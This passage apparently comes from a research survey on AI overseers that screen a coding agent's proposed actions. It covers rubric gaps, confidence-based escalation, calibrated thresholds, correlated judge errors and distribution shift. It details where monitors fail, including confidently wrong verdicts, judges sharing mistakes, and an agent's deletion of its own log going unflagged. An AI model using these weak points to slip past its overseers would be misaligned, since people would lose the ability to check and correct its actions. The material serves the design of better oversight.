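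The step changed little. Rubrics grew from 23.9 criteria to 24.6 on average. When the researchers ranked the same responses with these rubrics and with expert-written ones, the average correlation between the two rankings stayed at 0.362. The most likely explanation is that the draft rubrics already covered most of what the instructions stated outright. These figures don't measure how often each label was right.

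A different step helped more. The model wrote deliberately bad responses that the rubric might let through, and a reviewer model that had not seen the rubric listed their defects. After the system added criteria for those defects, the correlation rose to 0.388. The important gaps seem to have been criteria that nobody had written down, which the bad examples revealed.

An overseer could adapt the labels by listing the facts of a proposed action and marking whether any past ruling addresses each one. In the credentials deletion, the request and the backup would be "covered" and the credentials "uncovered". Rubricon itself fills the gaps it finds, but an overseer should send a case with an "uncovered" fact to a person, because otherwise the overseer would be making the ruling.

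*Autorubric* has a "cannot assess" verdict, but under the default instructions the judge should use it "rarely", for problems such as missing attachments or garbled text. For multiple-choice criteria, if the submission fits no option well, the judge should "select the closest match instead". That is sensible for grading essays, but it would teach an overseer to commit wrongly when no option fits.

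By default, the software also drops any criterion the judge could not assess and calculates the score from the rest. If a rubric has two criteria of equal weight and the judge can assess only one, a response that meets that one gets full marks, just like a response that meets both. Anyone who sees only the score will not know that the judge was unsure.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested whether a judge could recognise when a criterion did not apply, using 100 invented chatbot conversations. One criterion was how specific the chatbot's recommendations were, which does not apply if, for example, the user only wanted a definition. The reference labels marked nine conversations as "not applicable". Gemini 3 Flash marked 16, six of them correctly. It matched the labels in 87 conversations, but a judge that never used the option would have matched them in 91. The sample is small, and a language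 model wrote the reference labels, so the test mainly shows that offering the option does not ensure that a judge uses it well.

### What the failures have in common

The models did best when someone had already named what to look for. They compared lists of factors without error, and they did reasonably well at applying a stated criterion to a response. In one comparison on 367 criteria, Tkachenko and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini agreed with experts 72.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for people without the experts' training. The models did worse when the right answer was that nothing fitted, or when they had to decide which of several differences mattered.

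The models erred in both directions. Most generative models committed to an answer too readily in the citation test, whereas Jev often wrongly answered "none". Gemini 3 Flash missed a third of the conversations in which the criterion did not apply and gave ten false alarms. The models therefore struggle to tell real gaps from apparent ones, and simply telling them to be more careful would not fix this.

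A better approach is to have the model describe the case and an ordinary program compare that description with the stored rulings. The program also decides when to escalate, so the system does not depend on the model obeying an instruction to stop. This uses the model for what it does well, but it works only if the model mentions relevant facts that nobody has listed.

Some evidence suggests that language models can tell when nothing they have stored applies. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a model write criteria for due diligence, the review of contracts and records before a business deal. The model saw the instructions and documents for each task but not the rubric that senior professionals had written. On four new tasks, its criteria covered an average of 87.6% of those in the professionals' rubrics. However, the system had templates based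 on 16 similar tasks, and a language model judged which criteria matched.

However, the model produced far more criteria than anyone could use, so the system ranked them by how closely each resembled others in the pool. The top 60 covered only 34.9% of the professionals' criteria. This ranking favours whatever the model repeats, so a consideration it produces only once tends to drop out. An overseer that shortened its description of a case in the same way could lose the one unusual fact that should have sent the case to a person.

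A developer could test an overseer for this weakness using cases that people have already decided. The developer would remove credentials from the list of factors, show the overseer cases of deletion that involve credentials, and count how often its descriptions still mention them.

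## How does escalation based on uncertainty work?

An overseer can also estimate how likely its verdict is to be right and escalate the case when that estimate is too low, without checking whether any stored ruling applies. Researchers have studied this trigger since 1970, and recent versions can limit how often the overseer is wrong on the cases it doesn't escalate.

### The reject option

A reject option lets a model decline to answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace it to papers by Chow and Hellman. Chow's rule weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of declining. Suppose a mistake costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and declining costs c. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The model should therefore:

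answer if 1 − p < c, and otherwise decline

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining to answer is a fifth as bad as a mistake, so the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If a developer decides that a mistake about credentials is fifty times as bad as taking up a reviewer's time, c is 0.02 and the threshold is 98%. The general form of the rule, in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), compares c with the expected loss, so wrongly allowing an action can count for more than wrongly blocking one.

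The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability, but an overseer has only an estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Work on LLM judges therefore tries to improve the estimate or to choose a threshold that allows for its errors.

Coverage is the share of cases that the judge answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. A judge that answers 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 630 right has 70% coverage and 90% accuracy. A higher threshold usually lowers coverage and raises accuracy. Coverage does not measure whether the criteria apply. An overseer that confidently applied P1 to every deletion would have 100% coverage, even though P1 leaves many of those deletions undecided.

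Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. This is roughly the contrast between the stale backup and the credentials, except that "novelty" here means being too unlike the training examples. A separate filter can catch novelty by comparing each case with those examples before the model sees it. The methods below all rely instead on confidence, which comes from the model's own output and is a more natural test for ambiguity than for novelty.

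### Learning to defer

Chow's rule does not depend on who receives the case. Suppose an overseer is right in 70% of cases of some kind, and its threshold is 80%. It will escalate them all, even if human reviewers get only 60% of them right.

Learning to defer addresses this by training the model on the accuracy of the whole system, counting the human's answer whenever the model defers. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) presents it as a generalisation of the reject option. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains one function to predict the answer and another to decide whether the model or the expert should give it. The model can then focus on cases that the expert handles badly. Training this way requires knowing how well people do on the cases they would receive, which developers often don't measure.

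Handing a case over entirely can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the machine sees one feature of a case and the expert sees another. Each is right half the time, so no way of dividing the cases between them raises accuracy above 50%. A predictor that uses both features does better. An overseer that escalates should therefore send the reviewer its findings along with the case.

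### Where a judge's confidence comes from

The simplest way to measure the uncertainty of a language model acting as a judge is to use the probabilities it computes for its next word. If the verdict is "A" or "B", the developer can read off the probability of each. The developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, or run it several times and see how often it gives the same verdict.

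Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) introduced simulated annotators in *Trust or Escalate* to estimate a judge's confidence in its verdict. They show the judge a few verdicts from one human annotator and ask it to predict that person's verdict on the new case. They repeat this with examples from other annotators and average the probabilities. Confidence is low if the simulated annotators disagree.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, deal with a different problem, which is that judges comparing two responses often favour whichever comes first (or second). Their method asks for the comparison in both orders and averages the probability that response A is better:

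p̄ = (probability with A first + probability with A second) / 2

uncertainty = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)]

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The uncertainty is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. A judge that gives 0.95 in both orders has an uncertainty of 0.20.

A useful confidence score is higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 50%.

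| Source of confidence | GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval (Jung and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench (Badshah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 64% | 70% |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 45% |
| Agreement across repeated samples | not tested | 46% |
| Simulated annotators | 72% | 60% |
| Both orders averaged | not tested | 78% |

Badshah and colleagues found that stated confidence was close to useless, ranging from 45% to 50% across four judges and three benchmarks. Taking the majority verdict from repeated samples improved accuracy, but the level of agreement did not show which verdicts were right. A judge with a consistent bias can give the same wrong answer every time.

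The evidence for simulated annotators is mixed. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's word probabilities differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, and that simulated annotators cut this gap to 9.5 points. Replacing the annotators' verdicts with coin flips still cut it to 11 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from varying the examples, and little from imitating real people. In the *SCOPE* tests, simulated annotators did worse than plain word probabilities, but Badshah and colleagues counted the simulated votes instead of averaging their probabilities, so they tested a slightly different method.

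### A threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, uses a confidence score to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. The developer chooses a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable chance δ that the calibration goes wrong, such as 10%. The method looks for a threshold λ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ target

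It sets the threshold in four steps.

1. People label a set of calibration cases, usually 500 in the experiments, and the judge gives each a verdict and a confidence score.
2. Starting with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, a program counts the verdicts that the judge would keep and how many of them disagree with people.
3. From those counts, it calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
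4. It lowers the threshold until the bound exceeds the permitted rate, then keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose that at one threshold the judge keeps 200 calibration verdicts, of which 10 disagree with people. The observed disagreement rate is 5%, but the true rate may be higher. The upper bound is the highest true rate at which at least 10% of samples this size would have 10 or fewer disagreements. Here it is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes.

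At the next threshold, the judge keeps 300 verdicts, of which 24 disagree. The observed rate of 8% is below the permitted 10%, but the bound is about 10.4%, so the program goes back to the stricter threshold.

The bound depends heavily on the number of cases. One disagreement in 20 is also a rate of 5%, but its upper bound is about 18%. For the original 200 cases, a developer who accepts only a 5% chance of bad calibration gets a bound of 8.3% instead of 7.6%.

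When several people have labelled a case, "agreement with people" means agreement with the majority. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when humans disagree, scoring judges against pooled labels often makes the judges look as good as humans, or better. A judge could reach 90% agreement with the majority on cases where a large minority of people would have ruled the other way.

### From cheap judges to stronger ones

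Jung and colleagues also arrange judges in a cascade. A cheap model judges first, and a case moves to a stronger model only if the cheap one is not confident enough. They call this escalation, although the case goes to another model rather than a human. A human would receive only the cases that no model is confident enough to judge.

The program calibrates each judge on the cases that the earlier judges declined, since those are the ones it will receive. It also divides δ among the judges. With three judges and a δ of 10%, each gets about 3.3%, so the chance that at least one threshold is bad is at most 10%.

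The main test used Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two chatbots. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all since superseded. GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with users in about 78% of cases. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade answered 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper models handled 88.1% of those.

With a target of 85%, the cascade answered 63.2% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Two simpler methods that didn't use the upper bound met the target less often. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% met it in 0.1% of splits, and choosing the threshold from the observed error rate alone met it in 54%.

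Simulated annotators added little here for their cost. With five, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4-turbo once on every case. With one, it cost about two-thirds as much as GPT-4-turbo and still answered 60.9% of cases.

The judges tended to decline cases that people also found difficult. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 cases. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the judges had answered, compared with 82% on cases the judges had declined.

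### Answering more cases with a weaker promise

*SCOPE* sets its threshold using a running total. At a 10% error target, each correct verdict that the judge keeps subtracts 0.1 from the total, and each wrong one adds 0.9. *SCOPE* chooses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With 24 errors among 300 verdicts, the total is 276 × (−0.1) + 24 × 0.9 = −6, so *SCOPE* would accept the threshold that *Trust or Escalate* rejected.

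Badshah and colleagues tested four open models at this target. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people have judged, *SCOPE* answered 25% to 54% of cases, compared with 17% to 23% for *Trust or Escalate*. *SCOPE*'s average error was just under 10%. Part of the difference arises because the vote-counting version of simulated annotators has only three levels of confidence, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

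The other part comes from a weaker guarantee. *SCOPE* aims to keep the error below 10% on average over many possible calibration sets, while *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance that a developer's particular set produces a bad threshold. In a test on MT-Bench with a judge built for comparing responses, *SCOPE*'s error averaged 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of them. A developer who calibrates once would not know whether their own split exceeded the limit.

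Even the average guarantee seems to need a confidence score that is somewhat informative. A judge that is wrong a quarter of the time whatever its score has a 5.6% chance of getting its ten most confident calibration verdicts all correct, and ten correct verdicts are enough to satisfy the budget. When that happens, a quarter of the new verdicts it keeps will be wrong, not 10%. The published theorem rules this out, but its proof treats a new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, even though only the calibration cases determined the threshold.

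### Looking for evidence first

A judge may be unsure only because it lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is too uncertain, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the top three results. A second threshold determines whether the system accepts the new verdict. The system marks the remaining cases for human review, although the study did not include any reviewers.

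With an error target of 20%, the search raised the share of cases that one judge, Qwen3-8B, could answer on Natural Questions from 7% to 82%. But the search results made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the evidence, but one of their comparisons suggests another cause. The table gives the results for the same judge and error target on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

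| What happens when the judge is unsure | Cases answered |
|---|---|
| It declines | 5% |
| It reconsiders its own verdict | 7% |
| It gets the search instructions but no search results | 57% |
| It gets the search instructions and results | 74% |

Most of the gain on this benchmark appeared without any evidence, so the change in instructions may matter more than the search.

The guarantee relies on an upper bound that is valid only for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the program tries many pairs and keeps the one that answers the most cases. Correcting for this search cut the share of cases answered from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. Without the correction, the average error in the tests still stayed below the target.

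An overseer could use the same sequence to look for a missing fact, but not for a ruling that nobody has made.

### Choosing from a longer list

Pairwise methods work less well when a judge must choose among many options, because the probability is spread across more answers. A top answer with a 30% probability could be a clear favourite among ten or almost tied with two others.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the choice into two stages. In the first, the judge ranks the options for each calibration case, and the program records the rank of the human's choice. The program then sets a shortlist length so that the shortlist will include the human's choice about 90% of the time. With 99 calibration cases, it sorts the recorded ranks from best to worst and uses the 90th as the length. If that rank is third, every shortlist has three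 options.

In the second stage, the judge picks one option from the shortlist if its lead over the others is large enough. The program sets the minimum lead much as *Trust or Escalate* sets its threshold. If each stage has a 90% target, the overall target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. When the lead is too small, the system certifies no single answer, but whoever takes over the case still has the shortlist.

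With ten options, the largest judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with people in only 54% to 60% of cases when it had to answer every case. The two-stage method answered 64% to 72% of cases and met the 81% agreement target in at least 95% of splits. With a single threshold, the same judge and score answered 50% to 58% of cases and met the target in only 72% to 79% of splits. On a summarisation task, three-model cascades answered 77% to 81% of cases.

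Li and colleagues attribute the single-stage failures to confidence that no longer rises with agreement, but that is probably not the whole explanation. A program that starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure should remain reliable even if the scores are badly ordered, because it would stop early and answer fewer cases. Some of the failures may therefore come from how the researchers implemented the single-stage method.

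When an overseer has to choose which of several stored rulings governs a case, it could help to show the reviewer a shortlist of two or three instead of the whole store. But the method assumes that the human would choose exactly one option, so the developer would have to add "none of these" to the list. A list of nearly every ruling does little to narrow the choice, and *CS-WCP* (2026) recommends treating a large set of possible verdicts as a refusal to answer.

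### New cases must resemble the calibration cases

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that a new case is equally likely to appear at any position in a sequence containing it and the calibration cases.

Small differences between the calibration data and new cases may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. The cascade met its target in more than 90% of runs at every target level they tried.

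Larger changes broke the guarantee. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated *SCOPE* on RewardBench, where judges do well, and used it on the harder MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error was 15% to 20% instead of 10%. Calibrating on a harder benchmark and then using it on RewardBench made the judge too cautious, with errors of 3.5% to 6.7%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also found that when the mix of cases became harder, a single threshold missed its error target in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups of cases kept the error at or near the target. In another test, though, dividing cases by subject and difficulty reduced the share answered from 85% to 48%.

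Random mistakes in the calibration labels make the overseer more cautious. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, the share of MT-Bench cases that their smallest judge answered fell from 25% to 6%. With 20% reversed, it answered almost none. A mistake that reviewers make consistently would not have this effect, because the method would count the judge as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

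For a coding agent, the assumption could fail whenever the agent gets an update or users give it new kinds of work. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* calls for recalibration after any change to the task, the judge or the model under evaluation. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) proposes monitoring the thresholds for drift and recalibrating when they move too far. Recalibration need not require many labelled cases, since *SCOPE* got most of its benefit from about 200. But people can only label cases that have already come up, so recalibration may come too late for the first action of a new kind.

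## Does low confidence pick out the cases the criteria do not cover?

Low confidence picks out some of the cases the criteria do not cover, but it misses those that look routine. A confidence threshold escalates a case when the overseer is not sure enough that its verdict is right, while a precedent test escalates when no stored ruling settles the case. An overseer can be confident about a case that no ruling settles, or unsure about one that a ruling does settle. The table shows how each trigger would handle four deletions, using invented confidence levels.

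| Proposed deletion | Do P1 and P2 settle it? | Overseer's confidence | Low-confidence trigger | Precedent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and backed up, in a test environment | Yes | High | Allows | Allows |
| Backed up, but nobody requested it | Yes, under the reason model | Low | Escalates needlessly | Allows |
| Requested and backed up, but affects third parties | No | Low | Escalates | Escalates |
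| Requested and backed up, but touches credentials | No | High | Allows (a wrong commitment) | Escalates |

The overseer assigns as much confidence to the dangerous case, the credentials deletion, as it does to routine deletions, so any confidence threshold that lets routine deletions through will also let the credentials deletion through.

Both triggers can miss the deletion of the agent's own log. The precedent test treats the deletion as a repeat of P1 because no factor covers the log, and the low-confidence trigger doesn't fire if the overseer is confident in that match.

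### Confident answers when nothing fits

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave small decision models multiple-choice questions and set thresholds for answering, meant to keep errors below 10% of the questions answered. They then created gaps by deleting the correct option from some questions, so that every remaining option was wrong. With a threshold based on uncertainty alone, a model with 0.6 billion parameters still answered 64% of these questions, and a more accurate model with 4 billion answered 83%. Adding other warning signals reduced the larger model's figure to 59% on average, but it ranged from 28% to 86% across three training runs.

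Saeed and colleagues suggest that models may need a dedicated "none of the above" mechanism. In another of their tests, which included that option, half of the customer requests matched none of the 15 listed purposes, and the larger model chose correctly about 86% of the time. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model may detect a gap when "none" is an option and still show high confidence when it isn't.

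The researchers also measured how far each question's text was from earlier questions. This measure flagged none of the questions with a deleted answer, because their text had not changed. Whether a case is covered depends on what is in the store as well as on the case. If a developer withdraws P1, an ordinary deletion of backed-up data is no longer covered, but it looks as familiar as before.

Leaving a boundary unstated can have the same effect as leaving out an option. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested models on 300 invented emergency-room notes. A third of the patients needed resuscitation, a third were urgent but stable, and a third had minor complaints. The question was "Does the patient require immediate care?", and the answer key counted only the patients who needed resuscitation as "yes".

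Three of the six models in this comparison answered yes for every urgent patient too, so they got exactly two-thirds of the answers right. One of them, Gemma4-8B, had a calibration error of 33 percentage points, which is what a model gets if it assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right two-thirds of the time. When Delaunay reworded the question to exclude urgent cases, the five larger models stopped answering yes for them and scored between 84% and 97%.

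A person could reasonably have read the original question either way, but the models' confidence did not reflect that ambiguity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when a model settles on one reading of an open term, its confidence may apply only to that reading.

Some decision models return a number labelled "confidence" alongside their probabilities, which could look like a second source of evidence. Delaunay audited seven open models and found that the software running them calculated this number from the highest probability, p, and the number of options, K:

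confidence = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With three options and a top probability of 0.90, the confidence is 0.85. For a fixed number of options, confidence ranks cases in the same order as the top probability, so it adds nothing to a decision about which cases to escalate. The hosted version of Jev may use a different formula.

Judges can also be confident when they lack the information to decide. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to spot false statements in 200 general responses without any reference text. The models agreed with the human labels 54% to 56% of the time, which is close to guessing, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's confidence was no higher on its correct verdicts than on its errors. The models lacked evidence rather than a criterion, so the remedy would be to look something up. A trigger based on low confidence would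 prompt neither a lookup nor an escalation.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

An overseer may be unsure about a case because people disagree about it, or because the overseer doesn't know how they would rule. More labels reduce the second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but do not remove the first, called aleatoric. Lail (2026) proposes a way to separate them in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*.

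The judge predicts how a group of people would divide, for example 70% for allowing an action and 30% for blocking it. A small statistical model then calculates how many human labels that prediction should count as, a number Lail calls trust. If the trust is 5, the prediction counts as 3.5 labels for allowing and 1.5 for blocking. If three people then label the action as one to block, the totals become 3.5 and 4.5, and the estimated share who would allow it falls from 70% to 44%.

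The uncertainty about the next person's vote has two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

Here m is the estimated division of votes, p is the true division, and y is the next vote. H is entropy, which is highest when the votes divide evenly. The first term, the aleatoric part, measures how divided people probably are. The second, the epistemic part, measures how much the next vote would reveal about the true division. The model calculates both from the labels it has so far.

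The estimate can be an even split when nobody has voted and it rests only on the judge's prediction, which counts as just two labels. It can also be an even split when 98 people's votes, divided equally, are added to that prediction.

| | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human votes | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 98 human votes, evenly divided | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

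A trigger based on total uncertainty treats these cases alike, even though another vote would give the system some information in the first case and almost none in the second. Someone with authority might still have to settle the second case.

Lail tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, received a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would come out, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The error in the table ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a completely wrong one.

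| Information in the description | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge was most confident when it had no information about the dice, and its confidence fell sharply when it was told only that they were weighted. It may have been confident without that information because it treated an undescribed die as fair. An overseer could make the same mistake by treating a file as ordinary because its description mentions nothing unusual.

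Lail's estimate of the epistemic part did much better, with a correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true amount of disagreement. However, Lail had told the statistical model which of the four kinds of description each die had. The test therefore shows that the separation works given a good measure of the judge's knowledge, which an overseer would still have to find.

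The second test used real disagreement from the ChaosNLI dataset, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Lail's system was given between 0 and 10 of those labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Lail then used each escalation rule to choose a tenth of the pairs to receive more labels, and measured how much error those labels removed.

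| Which pairs the rule sent for labels | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Targeting ignorance removed 83% more error than targeting total uncertainty, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The statistical model weighted nearly every prediction the same, as equivalent to about five labels, so the pairs differed mainly in how many people had already judged them. The judge's stated confidence, which averaged above 90, did not track its errors.

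The near-tie is encouraging for an overseer. The number of labels on an item resembles the number of precedents on a point because both measure how much people have already decided, and counting either one requires no confidence score.

The analogy is limited because each set of labels in ChaosNLI was for a single pair of sentences, whereas precedents are about other cases. A thousand rulings on deletions of backed-up data are no guide to credentials if none of those deletions involved any. The useful count is the number of rulings in which a reviewer considered the feature in question, which is zero for credentials. Counting those rulings is a rougher version of the precedent test and requires the same list of features.

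A new case has no labels, so label counts cannot distinguish one new case from another. The system therefore needs to measure how familiar each case is, for example by its distance from labelled cases. Rules that send every sufficiently distant case to a person have their own guarantees. Testing whether such a measure beats a simple label count would require a dataset in which some items are much more familiar to the judge than others and many people have labelled each item. Lail found no public dataset with both properties.

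### Asking another judge

Demir's agreement gate sent a case to a person when two models disagreed, so it missed cases where both made the same error. Its value to an overseer therefore depends on how often judges share their most confident mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on 5,003 rubric judgments from seven benchmarks. They took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and checked the verdicts of three inexpensive language models on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%, which they estimated from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

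So about 4 of every 100 such verdicts would disagree with Jev and prompt an escalation, instead of the 50 expected under independence. Stronger models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern with another decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The inexpensive models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

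Some of these errors may be defensible answers, because several people had rated 72 of the 84 items and disagreed on 62 of them. Even so, disagreement among the models is still an unreliable trigger for escalation. If people are divided and every model takes the same side, comparing the models won't reveal a question that a person may need to settle.

A stronger model can still help when the first judge is unsure. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that Jev got wrong with confidence below 0.6. Jev gave a probability of 1 to its verdict on another 2,332 items. A second opinion would have changed almost nothing there, because the models were both right or both wrong on all but two. Most of the shared verdicts were correct, and some of the apparent errors came from faulty labels.

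A program that compares lists of factors can replace the second judge and provide a different kind of check. The program's mistakes come mainly from the description of the case. If a language model writes that description and leaves out the credentials, a second language model describing the same case may well leave them out too.

### What happens to guarantees when the cases change

A calibrated threshold keeps its guarantee only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. Saeed and colleagues measured how often the guarantee fails when new cases differ. They tested each model in nine changed settings, such as bank customers' questions or a different mix of news topics, across three training runs. Each of the 27 tests per model had a target of at most 10% errors among the answers.

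| How the threshold worked | Smaller model: tests over target | Larger model: tests over target |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Stricter of two thresholds, with extra signals | 3 of 27 | 2 of 27 |

For the last method, the researchers calibrated one threshold on familiar questions and another on deliberately different ones, then used whichever was stricter. They noticed this option only after seeing the results, so it needs another test. It also reduced the share of questions the larger model answered from 60% to 53%.

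Measuring unfamiliarity did not improve the decisions on individual questions. A score based on it alone ranked errors little better than chance, because models got some unfamiliar questions right and were confidently wrong on some familiar ones. Measuring unfamiliarity worked much better for detecting a change in the stream as a whole. When every new question came from a different subject or a new set of purposes, an alarm based on unfamiliarity went off in 97% to 98% of streams, after an average of 6 to 12 questions. An overseer could use such an alarm to become more cautious, but only after ruling on the first few cases of the new kind.

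*CS-WCP* outputs a set containing one or both of two possible answers. It is designed so that the set includes the right answer at least 90% of the time, even when the mix of cases changes. To do this, it divides cases into groups, estimates how common each group has become, and allows for errors in those estimates. Across 336 transfers from one task to another, the set included the right answer 88.2% of the time on average with the standard method and 96.2% with *CS-WCP*. The standard method fell below the 90% target in 128 transfers, compared with 48 for *CS-WCP*.

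But the sets contained 1.87 answers on average, so at least 87% of them must have included both answers. An overseer would have to escalate those cases.

No method can avoid this if the rule that links cases to answers may have changed. If the only possible answers are "allow" and "block", people might now allow everything or block everything. To guarantee that its sets contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time under both possibilities, a method must include each answer at least 90% of the time. Its sets must therefore contain at least 1.8 answers on average.

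This result applies directly to a novel feature. Past labels from cases without credentials don't determine how reviewers will rule when credentials are involved. Without an assumption connecting the two kinds of case, calibration cannot support a confident verdict on the new ones.

### What confidence does better

The precedent test is still not sufficient. It cannot account for a fact that nobody has listed, and it left most cases undecided in both the deletion example and the driving-licence study, including some that any sensible reviewer would find easy.

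An overseer can use its confidence to decide when to escalate without a list of factors, and low confidence often does identify errors. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise sent the case to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on 1,610 new comparisons, at 41% of the price, and sent 31% of them to GPT-6. On two harder sets of tasks, thresholds chosen with 100 labelled examples from each set matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but the system sent 74% of the cases to GPT-6. These cases had known right answers and went to a stronger model, so the results test whether low confidence detects errors but not whether it detects cases the criteria do not cover.

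An overseer's confidence can also reflect doubts that the precedent test ignores. An overseer that reads the details may be unsure whether a three-week-old backup counts, while the test records the backup only as present or absent. The agent's log might also lower the overseer's confidence, although no factor mentions the log. That would be an advantage over a fixed list, but the dice and the questions with deleted answers show why it is unreliable.

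### Combining the signals

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had a language model moderate content by answering yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". "Inconclusive evidence" meant that something in the content was missing or unclear, such as context from a transcript. "Inconclusive definition" meant that the policy did not settle the case, which is a coverage gap. A small statistical model then used these two flags, the answer probabilities and the language model's stated confidence to predict whether the verdict was right.

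The combination worked well on a set of English texts. With GPT-4o mini, an older model, the best single signal sent 331 of about 900 verdicts to people, while the combination sent 148. The published costs imply that each method caught about 100 of the 150 errors, so with the combination people could find nearly as many errors by reviewing less than half as many verdicts. Results on short videos were mixed, and for some models the combination ranked errors worse than the highest probability alone.

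The financial benefit looks overstated. Bachar and colleagues report costs of $38 for the combination and $132 for the best single signal, but their formula credits each caught error twice. At the prices their figures imply, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. With each error counted once, the total is about $122, only slightly less than the $127 cost of trusting every verdict. The saving is small because they priced a review at 64% of the cost of a mistake. For an action that could expose credentials, a review would cost much less relative to the damage.

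The flags still helped. Removing them raised costs, most visibly for two small Gemini models, though removing the answer probabilities usually did the most harm. The flags also show where to send a case. Bachar and colleagues send unclear content to senior reviewers and use policy gaps to prompt policy changes.

An overseer could use the same division, but it should not rely only on its own report of a gap. The model that overlooks the credentials is unlikely to raise the flag for them. A safer arrangement would keep the model's answer about coverage separate from the program's comparison with past rulings:

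| Precedent test | Overseer's own signals | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling settles the case | Confident, reports no gap | Follow the ruling |
| A ruling settles the case | Unsure, or reports a gap | Check the description for a missing or doubtful fact, and escalate if the doubt remains |
| No ruling settles the case | Unsure, or reports a gap | Escalate |
| No ruling settles the case | Confident, reports no gap | Escalate, at least where a mistake would be hard to undo |

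A developer can reduce the precedent test's excessive caution in the last row, for example by letting the overseer act on reversible cases whose verdicts it predicts confidently. The system should record those verdicts separately from human rulings. Otherwise the overseer could later cite its own guess as a precedent.

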